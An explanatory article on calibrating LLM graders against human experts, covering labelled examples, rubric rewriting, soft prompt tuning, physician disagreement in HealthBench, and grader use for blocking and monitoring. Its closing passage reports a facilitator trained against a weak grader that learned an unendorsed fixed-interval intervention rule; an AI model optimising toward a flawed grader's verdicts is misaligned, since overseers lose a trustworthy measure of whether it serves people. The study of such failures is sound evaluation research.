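This is weak evidence that EvalGen is better at choosing checks, because the researchers supplied its criteria and two of them also labelled the outputs. EvalGen's checks were therefore based on criteria from the people whose labels they had to match, whereas SPADE had to infer the criteria from the prompt. Knowing the criteria seems to have helped more than 84 additional labels did for the product descriptions, but for the summaries it only reduced the number of checks.

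A newer method, *AutoMetrics* (2025), generates metrics from about 80 labelled examples and improves rank correlation with people's ratings by up to 33.4 percent over earlier methods. Its automatic filter misses some metrics that match the ratings only by coincidence, and the paper recommends that domain experts help remove them.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

One EvalGen participant wanted to put the graded outputs into the grader's prompt as examples. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) did this for ChatInvent, an AstraZeneca assistant that uses chemistry software to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five researchers who work on AI for chemistry scored its answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clear structure and staying within the assistant's scope. Each score was 0, 0.5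 or 1, and the majority vote served as the reference. Of the four models tried as graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed most with the experts overall.

Granqvist and colleagues drew examples from 20 of the questions and tested the grader on the other ten. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average distance between the grader's score and the experts'. The examples raised agreement from 0.80 to 0.86. The test had only 40 scores, four for each of ten answers, so the gain amounts to five half-point steps. With a different split of the 30 questions, the gain could easily have been twice as large or zero.

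Without examples, Gemini scored seven of the 30 answers lower for completeness than the experts did, each by half a point. It marked down four of these because a table lacked the column of similarity scores that the question's instructions asked for. In two of those four, an expert had noted the same omission but still called the answer complete. The experts were judging whether the answer was useful in practice, and no one had written into the rubric that such omissions were acceptable. Adding examples reduced the number of overly strict scores from seven to five, but that count seems to include the questions the examples came from.

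Examples can teach a grader only the distinctions they contain. The experts' majority votes included no failures on relevance or clear structure, so the examples could not show the grader what failing either criterion looks like. The clinic would benefit from including borderline cases, such as a follow-up field the nurse barely accepted and one the nurse barely rejected.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) tests a more specific kind of example: people's annotations of other answers to the same request. Adding these to the graders' prompt raised agreement between every pair of four graders and brought the graders closer to the researchers' own labels on 30 test items. The clinic couldn't do this for new calls, because nobody has annotated summaries of them yet. But if it summarises the same 100 calls again after every change to its summary prompt, the nurse's comments on the first summaries can help grade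 the later ones.

### Rewriting the rubric from its errors

A rewritten rubric states the rule that the grader would otherwise have to infer from labelled examples, so people can check it. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite unclear clauses without human labels, agreement with people did not improve, so the methods below use such labels to guide the rewriting.

Adding one sentence to a grader's prompt can improve its agreement with people. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving the design of software. The grader was too lenient, with a false positive rate of 43 percent. After the researchers added a sentence asking for conservative judgments, Cohen's kappa between the grader and the majority of human votes rose from 0.40 to 0.48. With the newer GPT-5.5 as the grader, kappa was 0.59, so it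 makes sense to try a better model before spending days on the wording.

*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoCalibrate, an early automatic method in which GPT-4 writes the criteria from experts' scores. For news summaries, GPT-4 receives four to 12 summaries with their scores and infers rules that would explain the scores. Repeating this with different samples gives 60 drafts of the criteria for each quality, such as fluency. A program tests every draft on the labelled summaries and keeps the ones whose scores correlate best with the experts'. GPT-4 then looks at cases where a draft led to a very different score from the expert's, and changes, rewords or adds rules. Finally, the program picks the version with the highest correlation.

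On one collection of news summaries, GPT-4's average Kendall's tau with the experts was 0.516 without criteria and 0.573 with AutoCalibrate. In ten comparisons across several tasks, about two thirds of the gain in correlation came from drafting the criteria and one third from refining them. The baseline prompt named only the quality to be graded and the rating scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned criteria are better than ones an expert would write.

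Refinement can also add surprising rules to the criteria, such as a fluency rule that a summary should not be a list of bullet points. Adding this rule brought the scores slightly closer to the experts', though many editors would call it a matter of format. Liu and colleagues don't describe any held-out labels, so picking the best of more than 60 versions probably made the result look better than it is.

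*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports overfitting of this kind. Over six rounds, the researchers rewrote the prompt of a grader for code quality and compared its verdicts with expert labels for 54 software projects. The tuning fitted the grader to a subset of ten cases rather than to human judgment in general.

#### Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose the nurse fails a summary because it gives the wrong dose, and the grader fails it for being wordy. Their labels agree, so fitting the grader to labels alone won't correct this. But a model that revises the summary based on the grader's reason will shorten the text and leave the wrong dose in place.

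Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, developed a method for this problem at Netflix. There, a model writes one-sentence explanations of why a viewer might like a title, based on something they have already watched. The researchers had about 900 explanations with human labels. Slightly more than half were failures, and each failure came with a written reason. They tuned a separate grader for each of three mandatory criteria. Their method, Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning, repeats these steps:

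1. The grader applies the current rubric to the training and validation explanations and gives a verdict and a reason for each.
2. A program scores the rubric on the validation explanations and saves it if it is the best so far. The process stops if all the measures are good enough.
3. Where the person and the grader both failed an explanation, a second model decides whether their reasons match.
4. A third model receives the rubric, the wrong verdicts and the right verdicts with wrong reasons, and writes a new rubric.

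The score in step 2 is

*s* = 3 × coverage + (1 − false failure rate) + reason agreement.

Coverage is the share of explanations failed by people that the grader also fails, and reason agreement is the share that it fails for the same reason. If people fail 100 explanations and the grader fails 80 of them, 60 for the same reason, coverage is 0.8 and reason agreement is 0.6. Coverage has triple weight because viewers may see a bad explanation that passes, while a good one that fails only goes back for revision.

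Kong and colleagues compared the method with a version in which the third model saw only the wrong verdicts. They ran both eight times, dividing the data differently each time, and tested the final rubrics on held-out explanations. The results differed by criterion:

- On one criterion, comparing reasons raised coverage more, but the grader also failed more good explanations.
- On another, the original rubric was already so good that the two versions were indistinguishable.
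- On the last, the label-only version lowered coverage and reason agreement in every round, so the program went back to roughly the original rubric. Comparing reasons improved both measures and slightly reduced false failures.

The written reasons therefore seem to help where the original rubric leaves room for improvement. Part of the gain could instead come from the extra examples the third model received when it saw the mismatched reasons. The model that compared reasons appears reliable, as it agreed with people on 98.6 percent of 300 pairs. Netflix has not disclosed the criteria or the models, so it is hard to predict how well the method would work elsewhere.

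At the clinic, the nurse could give reasons while labelling with little extra effort. If even labels take too much work to collect, records of what happened later may serve instead. *AutoRefine* (2026) tunes a grader of computer code on the outcomes of the workflow. A "teacher" either explains each outcome or withholds it from use as a label. The clinic could record whether a doctor edited a summary before filing it. Such records are noisy, since a doctor may edit a good summary out of habit or leave a bad one unedited for lack of time.

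#### The grader in service

At Netflix, the tuned graders check every explanation before viewers see it. If an explanation fails, the model that wrote it receives the grader's reason and tries again, up to three times. The system drops any explanation that still fails, and more than 75 percent pass. In a trial with 1,000 explanations, three strong models got at least 80 percent of the benefit of retrying within three or four attempts. A weaker model's pass rate stayed below 50 percent even after 12 attempts.

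Retries also give a bad explanation more chances to get through. Suppose a model makes the same mistake in all four attempts, and the grader catches it 90 percent of the time. If the grader's errors are independent, the mistake has a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting through. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent when the attempts are similar, but an explanation that passes on the fourth attempt is still more suspect than one that passes on the first.

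Netflix can look for this problem, because people label about 300 explanations a week, taken separately from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that the system dropped. At least three people judge each explanation, and the majority sets the correct label. On each measure, such as coverage, the system raises an alert if

grader's result < average result of the raters − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' results.

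This rule allows for weeks in which the explanations are hard to judge, but it can be very lenient. If three raters score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the grader can fall to 0.65 without an alert. During the main trial, the grader never fell below the limit, so the automatic retuning that an alert would trigger has not yet run on the live service. The people doing the weekly review still found faults that the measures did not detect. For example, some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials with similar tags but very different cultural settings. When a fault like this recurs, Netflix's writers revise the guidelines that the raters follow and that the graders' rubrics are based on.

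That trial lasted five weeks and involved tens of millions of members. Those who saw explanations watched 0.2 percent more titles that were new to them, and 0.3 percent more of their sessions ended with something to watch. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the trial measured the value of having them. How much the tuned graders contributed remains unknown.

### Training the grader's parameters

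A language model converts the text of its prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning puts extra vectors in front of them that correspond to no words, and adjusts their numbers until the model gives the desired answers. The model itself stays unchanged. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used 32 such vectors for each grader. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes about 131,000 adjustable numbers alongside the model's 8 billion fixed ones. For each labelled reply, training reduces

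loss = −log *p*(correct score | vectors, rubric, reply),

which is small when the model gives the human score a high probability.

The data were 9,615 shopping chatbot replies for training and 1,941 for testing. Three people had scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and their rounded average served as the correct score. Adding trained vectors to four open models improved every model's agreement with the human scores on all three qualities. Vectors of random numbers did worse in nearly every case, so most of the gain came from the training.

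Much of this gain came from correcting how some of the original graders used the scale. With a short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 for toxicity because it partly reversed the scale. Reversing its scores would have given 0.39. The longer guideline that the human annotators had used raised alpha to 0.64, and training raised it to about 0.75. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the guideline alone raised alpha for toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76. A developer should therefore try a full guideline before collecting thousands of labels.

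With trained vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. But the GPT models had only the short rubric, so they might have done better with the guideline or examples. The researchers started the training in two ways and reported whichever did better on the test data. This probably matters little for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose results hardly varied between runs, but more for the smallest Llama model, whose results varied a lot.

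The vectors trained on toxicity also worked to some extent on ToxiGen, a set of short texts that are not chatbot replies, where alpha reached 0.62 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B. The training had therefore taught the graders something about toxicity beyond the scoring habits in the shopping data. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues trained graders on answers to health questions, and the training hardly changed which answers scored higher.

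The main drawback of trained vectors is that nobody can read what the grader has learned. When Janusko and colleagues deleted the rubric and trained vectors to work without it, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people at least as well as before. The vectors had replaced the rubric, so even when a rubric is present, it may no longer describe the standard the grader applies. The vectors are also specific to one model, and the researchers did not test whether they work in another.

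### Comparing the methods

The table shows how many labelled outputs each study had and how long the nurse would need to label that many summaries at two minutes each. The studies did not test how few would be enough.

| Method | Labelled outputs | Nurse's time | What people can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing checks with EvalGen | 16 per task | About half an hour | The code and the grader's prompts |
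| Choosing checks with SPADE | About 75 per prompt | 2.5 hours | The code and the grader's prompts |
| Examples in the prompt, Granqvist and colleagues | 20, plus 10 for testing | 1 hour | The examples, but not the rule the grader infers from them |
| Rewriting the rubric, Kong and colleagues | About 900, including those for testing | 30 hours, plus time to write reasons | The rubric and every change to it |
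| Training vectors, Janusko and colleagues | 9,615, plus 1,941 for testing | 385 hours | Nothing |

The risk of overfitting depends on how many versions a method can try per label. With thousands of labels, soft prompt tuning improved agreement on held-out replies even though it adjusts the most parameters. Rewriting a prompt changes only a few sentences, but six rounds of it fitted the code-quality grader to ten cases. EvalGen tries only a few candidates per criterion, but it has very few labels for choosing among them.

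A readable result helps catch overfitting. Suppose four of the clinic's bad summaries happen to come from calls about children, and a model adds the rule "Be stricter with calls about children." The nurse can see that the rule is an accident of the sample and delete it. If a trained vector picked up the same pattern, people might not notice until they compared the grader's errors on calls about children with its errors on calls about adults.

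With 100 labelled summaries for development, the clinic could use code to check the length and headings, put a few borderline examples in the grader's prompt, and have a model propose rubric changes for the nurse to approve. The clinic has far too few labels to use Janusko and colleagues' method.

### When the criterion was misread

More labels may not help if the checks test for the wrong thing. This happened to an EvalGen participant who did not want Nike extracted from a tweet containing #Nike. If an output lists "Nike" without the # sign, the participant grades it as bad, but every candidate check passes it because they all look for the sign, which is absent. The grade lowers all the checks' scores without changing their order, so the tool keeps choosing the same kind of check. Four participants were confused because their grades seemed to have little effect on some checks.

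The right check has to compare the output with the tweet to see whether Nike appears in the tweet only as a hashtag. EvalGen can't choose such a check if GPT-4 never wrote one. A grader that saw the tweet and several such examples might infer the rule, but the label "bad" also fits other rules, such as one against listing Nike when the tweet isn't really about it. If the sample contains no output that lists a hashtag's name without the # sign, someone who objects only to the sign would give the same grades as someone who also objects to the name, and no method could tell from the labels which meaning is right.

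The participant would settle it by saying, "Nike is only in the tweet as a hashtag, so leave it out." The developer can then replace "no hashtags" with "no entity that appears in the tweet only as a hashtag" and generate new candidates. If all the candidates for a criterion match the grades badly, the developer should ask what the person means before asking for more grades. For a short piece of code, showing it to someone who can read it may be enough. The same participant said seeing the code would be quicker, because they already had an implementation in mind and could easily check it.

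## Disagreement among experts

The clinic has mostly relied on one nurse's labels. If a second nurse labels the same summaries, some verdicts will differ, and the clinic has to decide which ones its grader should match.

OpenAI encountered disagreement among experts when it tested the grader for HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. Physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether the same chatbot replies met 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. Agreement between two physicians ranged from 55 to 75 percent, as did agreement between the model and a physician.

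Physicians judging the same reply on the same criterion gave the same verdict 77.5 percent of the time. But 77.0 percent of all their verdicts were "met", so a grader that marked every criterion as met would match a physician about as often. The reported range of 55 to 75 percent is lower, presumably because it comes from a measure, like macro F1, on which such a grader scores poorly.

A grader can also agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that 87 percent of the time, each physician independently gives the verdict that most colleagues would give. Two physicians then agree 77 percent of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), but a grader that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each of them 87 percent of the time. On HealthBench's labels, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians scored against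 each other. On a smaller sample of 52 of the cases, graders tested for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, scored lower than the physicians did against each other (about 0.67 versus 0.728).

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Nearly all the cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of them. HealthBench's developers had suggested many causes of disagreement, including unclear criteria, unclear conversations, and differences in specialty and risk tolerance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much some of these contribute.

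They began with variance decomposition, which divides the variation in a set of numbers among its possible sources. Each verdict counts as 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and the model treats it as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

Differences in how lenient physicians are explain only 2.4 percent of the variation in their pass/fail judgments. Differences between criteria explain 15.8 percent, because replies meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8 percent depends on the particular case.

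The 2.4 percent share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often a physician passes replies. One physician might pass 69 percent of the same replies and another 82 percent, which matters if the clinic reports a failure rate based on one person's labels. These differences explain few of the splits, however. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with outlying patterns, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

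Disagreement accounts for only part of the remainder. Some replies clearly meet a criterion and others clearly don't, and the remainder includes these differences because the model has no separate term for them. The split rate can be used to roughly estimate the size of each part. Two verdicts on the same case differ 22.5 percent of the time, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, compared with 0.18 in total. Disagreement about the same reply therefore makes up about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points, and differences between replies that physicians agreed on make up the other 22 or so.

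In a second analysis, the criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether experts disagreed, depending on the method. Criteria that call for a value judgment drew slightly more disagreement than factual ones, and no medical specialty differed clearly from the others.

Physicians disagreed most on borderline replies. They disagreed in 38.5 percent of cases when fewer than half of the verdicts on a reply were "met", and in 1.9 percent when more than 94 percent of the verdicts were "met". Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same verdicts define both the quality of the reply and the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case in question and estimated quality from the rest, the pattern remained but explained only 3 percent of the variation.

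### Rewriting criteria and supplying context

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two reasons why a task may have no single correct answer. The task can be ambiguous because there is too little context to tell what somebody meant, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept. More context helps with ambiguity, and a better definition helps with vagueness.

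HealthBench provides some evidence about how context relates to disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on what kind of uncertainty each conversation contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these descriptions with the splits in 8,526 cases. The table shows the odds of a split (the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one) relative to conversations with no uncertainty, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

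| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Relative odds of a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Medical ambiguity makes no difference to how much physicians disagree, possibly because physicians who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that a reply should say the evidence is unclear. But when the patient's age or medicines are missing, each physician may assume something different and judge the reply accordingly.

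The comparison doesn't prove that adding the context would remove the disagreement, because it doesn't hold the criterion constant. Criteria on whether a reply seeks more context had the highest split rate of any group, at 30 percent, so they may account for some of the effect. The type of uncertainty also explains only 3.4 percent of the variation in splits, so most splits would probably remain even with the context added.

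Still, the clinic can easily supply context. Suppose a summary says "continue the current dose" because the doctor said that on the call. One nurse passes it, assuming the reader has the patient's chart, and another fails it because the dose is missing. The clinic can tell both nurses and the grader which people read the summaries and what else those people can see.

Borgohain and Mariathas are pessimistic about rewriting criteria because differences between criteria explain so little of the disagreement. But their analysis can show only that the 34 criteria produce similar amounts of disagreement. If all of them were equally vague, differences between them would explain none of the variation in disagreement, yet rewriting them all might help a great deal. The clinic's first draft may also contain a few criteria that are much worse than the rest.

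Disagreement among graders can help find those. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that audit hospital records, for example to check whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Clinicians wrote a rubric for each of 25 kinds of audit, listing steps the agent must take and shortcuts it must avoid. Five graders each applied the rubrics to every investigation three times. Each grader was consistent across its three attempts, but the graders disagreed with one another enough that 16 percent of the criteria were marked as contested.

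The most contested criteria included one about a hidden time window for scaling back antibiotics and one about heart-failure treatment, where the right therapy depends on the era. Experts who independently audited the rubrics had flagged the same criteria as under-specified. Chatrath and colleagues return contested criteria to experts for revision. This is safer than Han and Kim's approach, in which a model rewords them without human labels.

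Splits among models can also identify difficult outputs. Chatrath and colleagues used the majority verdict of three models as the reference for the audits. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the majority in all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 where one model dissented. The clinicians had read the models' reports before deciding, which probably raised these figures. Even so, splits among models look more useful than the text itself, from which Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict disagreement. The clinic could have a second nurse review the summaries on which its graders disagree, along with a few on which they agree, in case the graders all make the same mistake.

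### When two groups of physicians grade the same answers

A grader's measured accuracy depends on whose labels the clinic uses. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, had two groups of physicians grade answers by 11 models to 250 Chinese medical cases, with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, for a total of 82,500 decisions from each group. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, who are still in training. The second had 45, all of attending rank or higher. The table shows each grader's macro F1 against the two groups.

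| Grader | Mostly residents | Attending rank or higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 |

All three graders agreed more with the less experienced group, so a developer who had only that group's labels would report a better grader. GPT-5.1 was also stricter than either group of physicians, marking 36.9 percent of criteria as met, compared with their 51.0 and 54.3 percent.

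Macro F1 between the two groups averaged 0.772 across the 11 models, so the trained grader agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. Its training labels were for other models' answers, but if the same physicians provided them, the grader may have learned some of their labeling habits.

Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's. Zheng and colleagues link low agreement to plausible answers that leave something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. This fits the finding that physicians split on borderline replies. But the number of physicians in the second group who labelled each model's answers also varied. It was above 20 for the four models with the highest agreement and between 4 and 12 for the other seven, so one or two unusual physicians could have had a large effect on those seven.

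### Whose judgment the grader should follow

The simplest choice is to put one expert in charge. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, starts by finding a "principal domain expert" and then tests the grader against that person's judgments. One expert's labels are quick to collect and follow a single standard. The developer also knows whom to ask when a criterion is unclear, and that person is responsible for the answer.

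A grader aligned with one expert learns that person's blind spots along with their expertise. If nurses disagree as often as HealthBench's physicians, replacing the lead nurse would change more than a fifth of the verdicts, and the clinic couldn't detect this from one set of labels. To estimate the disagreement, it could have a second nurse label 50 of the same summaries. If the two differ on only three or four, one expert is probably enough.

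A majority vote works well when experts disagree because of careless mistakes. If three nurses each give the correct verdict 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is correct 94 percent of the time. But this takes three times as much labelling, and HealthBench usually has only two physicians per case, who can't produce a majority when they disagree.

Majority voting can produce the wrong label when most of the experts miss an error that a minority catches. Suppose a summary omits a drug that interacts with the new prescription. One nurse fails the summary for that reason, but two others overlook the interaction and pass it. The majority label is "good", and a grader fitted to it learns to pass summaries with such omissions. A clinic should at least read the reasons behind split votes on criteria that affect safety.

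Discussion lets a dissenting expert explain their view, and it can lead to a clearer criterion, which a vote can't. But it takes the time of several experts at once, and the most senior or most confident person may win regardless of the merits. The Delphi method reduces that person's influence by having experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds, but it takes even longer.

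Comparing a grader with experts requires care when the labels were settled after the experts disagreed. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged 911 items with identical wording and agreed on 75.6 percent, with a macro F1 of 0.756. After a further review resolved the disputes, the same physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the resolved labels. A grader that scored 0.80 against those labels would look better than the physicians if compared with 0.756, but worse if compared with 0.858 and 0.898. The two higher scores are inflated because the physicians' own verdicts helped determine the resolved labels. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving one person out when setting the labels.

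#### Keeping the spread of judgments

The clinic can also keep all the verdicts instead of reducing them to one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single correct label may not exist when people can reasonably interpret a criterion in more than one way. The paper compares forced choice, where the nurse would have to pick "good" or "bad", with response sets, where the nurse would select every reasonable verdict, which can be both.

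Suppose either verdict is reasonable for 30 of 100 summaries, and the nurse passes all 30 when forced to choose. Grader A fails those 30 but judges the other 70 correctly, so it agrees with the nurse on 70 summaries. Grader B passes the 30 but gets 15 of the others wrong, so it agrees on 85. B scores higher against the forced choices, but A scores higher if the nurse can mark both verdicts as reasonable (a response set), because A then has no unreasonable judgments and B has 15.

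Because grader A is strict, clinic staff would still have to recheck 30 usable summaries. But instructing A to pass doubtful summaries might correct that, while B's errors on clear summaries could have many causes. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that developers who test graders with forced choices can end up selecting one that performs up to 31 percent worse than the one they would have selected using response sets.

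When nurses disagree about a summary, the clinic can decide whether to use it by setting a threshold for how many must object. It might withhold a summary if even one nurse in three sees a privacy leak, but withhold it for poor wording only if two in three object. A majority vote applies the same threshold to every criterion, however serious the fault.

This approach needs several labels per summary, and a share based on three nurses' labels is a very rough estimate. A nurse who is tired or wants to avoid a decision may also select both verdicts too often. An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) points out that labels can differ because people interpret the task differently, make accidental errors, or pick different answers when they find both reasonable. Response sets help with the last cause. To detect accidental errors, the clinic would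 have to show nurses some summaries twice. HealthBench did not do this with its physicians.

### Who decides on the criteria

People may agree on how to apply a criterion but disagree about whether it belongs in the rubric. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams, four from industry and six from universities. The teams had clear hierarchies, and one party usually had the final say over the criteria, though that party's role on the team varied. Typically, domain experts contributed requirements, and developers or project leads decided which to implement.

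One participant said of the criteria that the people in charge "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". A team that chooses criteria this way can end up with a grader that agrees well with experts on an incomplete rubric. Experts also said they wanted to consult colleagues about difficult cases, but some wanted time to think alone first. Five of the ten participants had worked on the same teaching chatbot, so the interviews cover fewer than ten teams.

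Chiang and colleagues then built MultEval, a tool in which a team revises criteria by proposal:

1. An evaluator edits a criterion in a private workspace and runs it on outputs to see which verdicts change.
2. The evaluator submits the new wording as a proposal and can attach outputs that show its effect.
3. Colleagues test the proposal, comment on it, and vote for or against it.
4. An administrator accepts or rejects it, and the tool keeps a history of every version with its author's role.

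The tool also suggests what kind of disagreement lies behind a proposal, using five categories from research on how groups reach consensus. The table shows how each category applies to the clinic, with a possible remedy.

| Difference in | Example at the clinic | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | One nurse counts a referral as follow-up, another doesn't | Define the term |
| Mental model | One nurse expects the grader to recognise brand names of drugs, another doesn't | Run the criterion on examples |
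| Information | Only one nurse knows that the pharmacy never sees the summaries | Share the fact |
| Goals | One nurse wants a quick overview for the next call, another a full record in case of complaints | Have the person responsible for the system decide |
| Taste | One nurse prefers full sentences, another short notes | Take a vote |

The categories are hard to tell apart. Two of the researchers independently sorted 40 model-written proposals. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 for differences in meaning and 0.41 for goals, but close to zero for the other three categories. They then discussed every disputed proposal until they agreed, and used the resulting labels as the correct answers for testing the tool. Those labels don't show that the researchers' initial agreement on three of the categories was near chance. GPT-5.4-mini's alpha against the agreed labels was between 0.23 and 0.61, so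 its diagnosis can prompt discussion but shouldn't be treated as final.

Four teaching experts from one university tried the tool MultEval in a 90-minute session. They had 26 chatbot answers to lecturers' questions. They spent ten minutes writing criteria alone and 30 minutes working on them together. Before using the tool much, they compared their lists, removed duplicates and agreed on vocabulary. One expert estimated that they would have had two or three criteria instead of seven if they had worked separately.

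The session hardly tested the review mechanism. The experts were on a video call and resolved their few disagreements by talking. They first declined to appoint an administrator because "we're all equal". The administrator they later chose accepted every proposal without review and saw the role as purely logistical. The experts also shared a profession and an employer. They said they would have argued harder if the criteria had produced unexpected verdicts or contradicted their own teaching philosophy, but they had little time to see the criteria applied. The study did not measure whether the group's criteria improved a grader's agreement with anyone.

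Chiang and colleagues conclude that tools should let authority develop gradually as a team comes to understand its criteria. That suits a group of equals deciding what makes teaching advice good. But the clinic has a legal duty to protect patients' information, so before anyone starts labelling, it should name the person who decides on the privacy criterion. The nurses can work out the wording of the follow-up field among themselves and can take it to the lead nurse if they still disagree after looking at the same examples.

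## Validators in use

After testing a validator, the clinic can use it to block bad summaries, monitor how common they are, or train the model that writes the summaries. An error rate that is harmless in one use can cause serious problems in another.

### Blocking outputs

If a better prompt cuts the share of bad summaries from 20 percent to 5 percent, 50 of every 1,000 summaries are bad. The grader still has a coverage of 0.60 and a false failure rate of 0.10, so it stops 30 of the 50 bad summaries and 95 of the 950 good ones. Of the summaries it stops, 76 percent are good. That figure was 40 percent with the old prompt, and it rose because the grader now receives more good summaries and fewer bad ones.

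How much this matters depends on what happens to the summaries the grader fails. If a nurse reads all 125 at two minutes each, the work takes just over four hours, compared with 33 for the whole batch. Of the 875 that pass, 20 are bad, or 2.3 percent, down from 5 percent before grading. That may be a good use of the nurse's time. If the system instead discards every summary the grader fails, it throws out about three good ones for every bad one.

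At the same coverage, the false failure rate would have to fall to about 3 percent for half of the stopped summaries to be bad. The clinic could instead have a second grader check the 125 stopped summaries. If that grader had the same error rates but made its errors independently, it would also fail 18 of the 30 bad summaries and nine or ten of the 95 good ones. Most of the summaries still stopped would then be bad, but overall coverage would drop to 0.36. Real graders make many of the same errors, so the second one would probably clear fewer of the good summaries.

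Practitioners therefore tend to block outputs only with simple checks. According to hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, these checks typically run in a few milliseconds and look for clear-cut, serious failures such as leaked personal data or malformed code. Teams log every time such a check fires and treat a false alarm as a bug in the product. Hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* advises almost never making a user wait for a slow model grader. It adds that a missed fault may be worse than a false alarm in medical advice, while the reverse may be true in creative work.

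This advice comes from experience rather than measurement, and the clinic's case is somewhat different because nobody is waiting for the summary on a screen. Netflix also lets graders block its recommendation explanations. The clinic could reasonably use both a code check and a grader to block summaries that fail on privacy, send the blocked summaries to a nurse, and monitor readability without blocking on it.

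### Monitoring a system

In monitoring, the grader runs after the summaries have gone out, and the clinic charts its verdicts. The grader above would fail 12.5 percent of summaries when only 5 percent are bad. The clinic can accept that, because it can correct the failure rate for the grader's known errors and the verdicts don't decide what happens to any single summary.

Because of those errors, if the true share doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the reported rate would rise only to 15 percent. That rise could easily be chance in a clinic with 1,000 summaries a month. A busier clinic with 4,000 a month would notice it, because the rise would be more than three standard errors.

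A bigger danger is that the grader itself changes, because the chart then moves even though the summaries haven't changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell these two cases apart. Its experiments altered a grader in two ways, by replacing it with a smaller model and by giving it a harsher prompt that told it to pick the lower score when two scores seemed equally suitable. The clinic can check for this cheaply by keeping 200 old summaries and grading them again every month. The summaries are fixed, so any shift beyond the grader's usual variation between runs must come from a change in the grader.

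### Training against a grader

A wrong verdict in blocking or monitoring affects one summary or one point on a chart, but in training, the system learns to produce more of whatever the grader passes, including outputs it passes by mistake.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*. They wanted an AI facilitator for three-person text discussions, such as debating a policy, dividing money or choosing a charity. The facilitator follows a "playbook" of written rules, which starts empty. In each of 30 rounds, one model reads ten recorded conversations with the participants' feedback and draws lessons, and another edits the rules. A grader then compares what the facilitator would do under the old and new playbooks at the same moment in a conversation, and its reasons inform the next round of edits.

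With the first version of its rubric, the grader agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29. When the researchers used this version for learning, the playbook ended up with a rule that the facilitator must step in at a fixed interval of participant turns. No human annotator had endorsed such a schedule.

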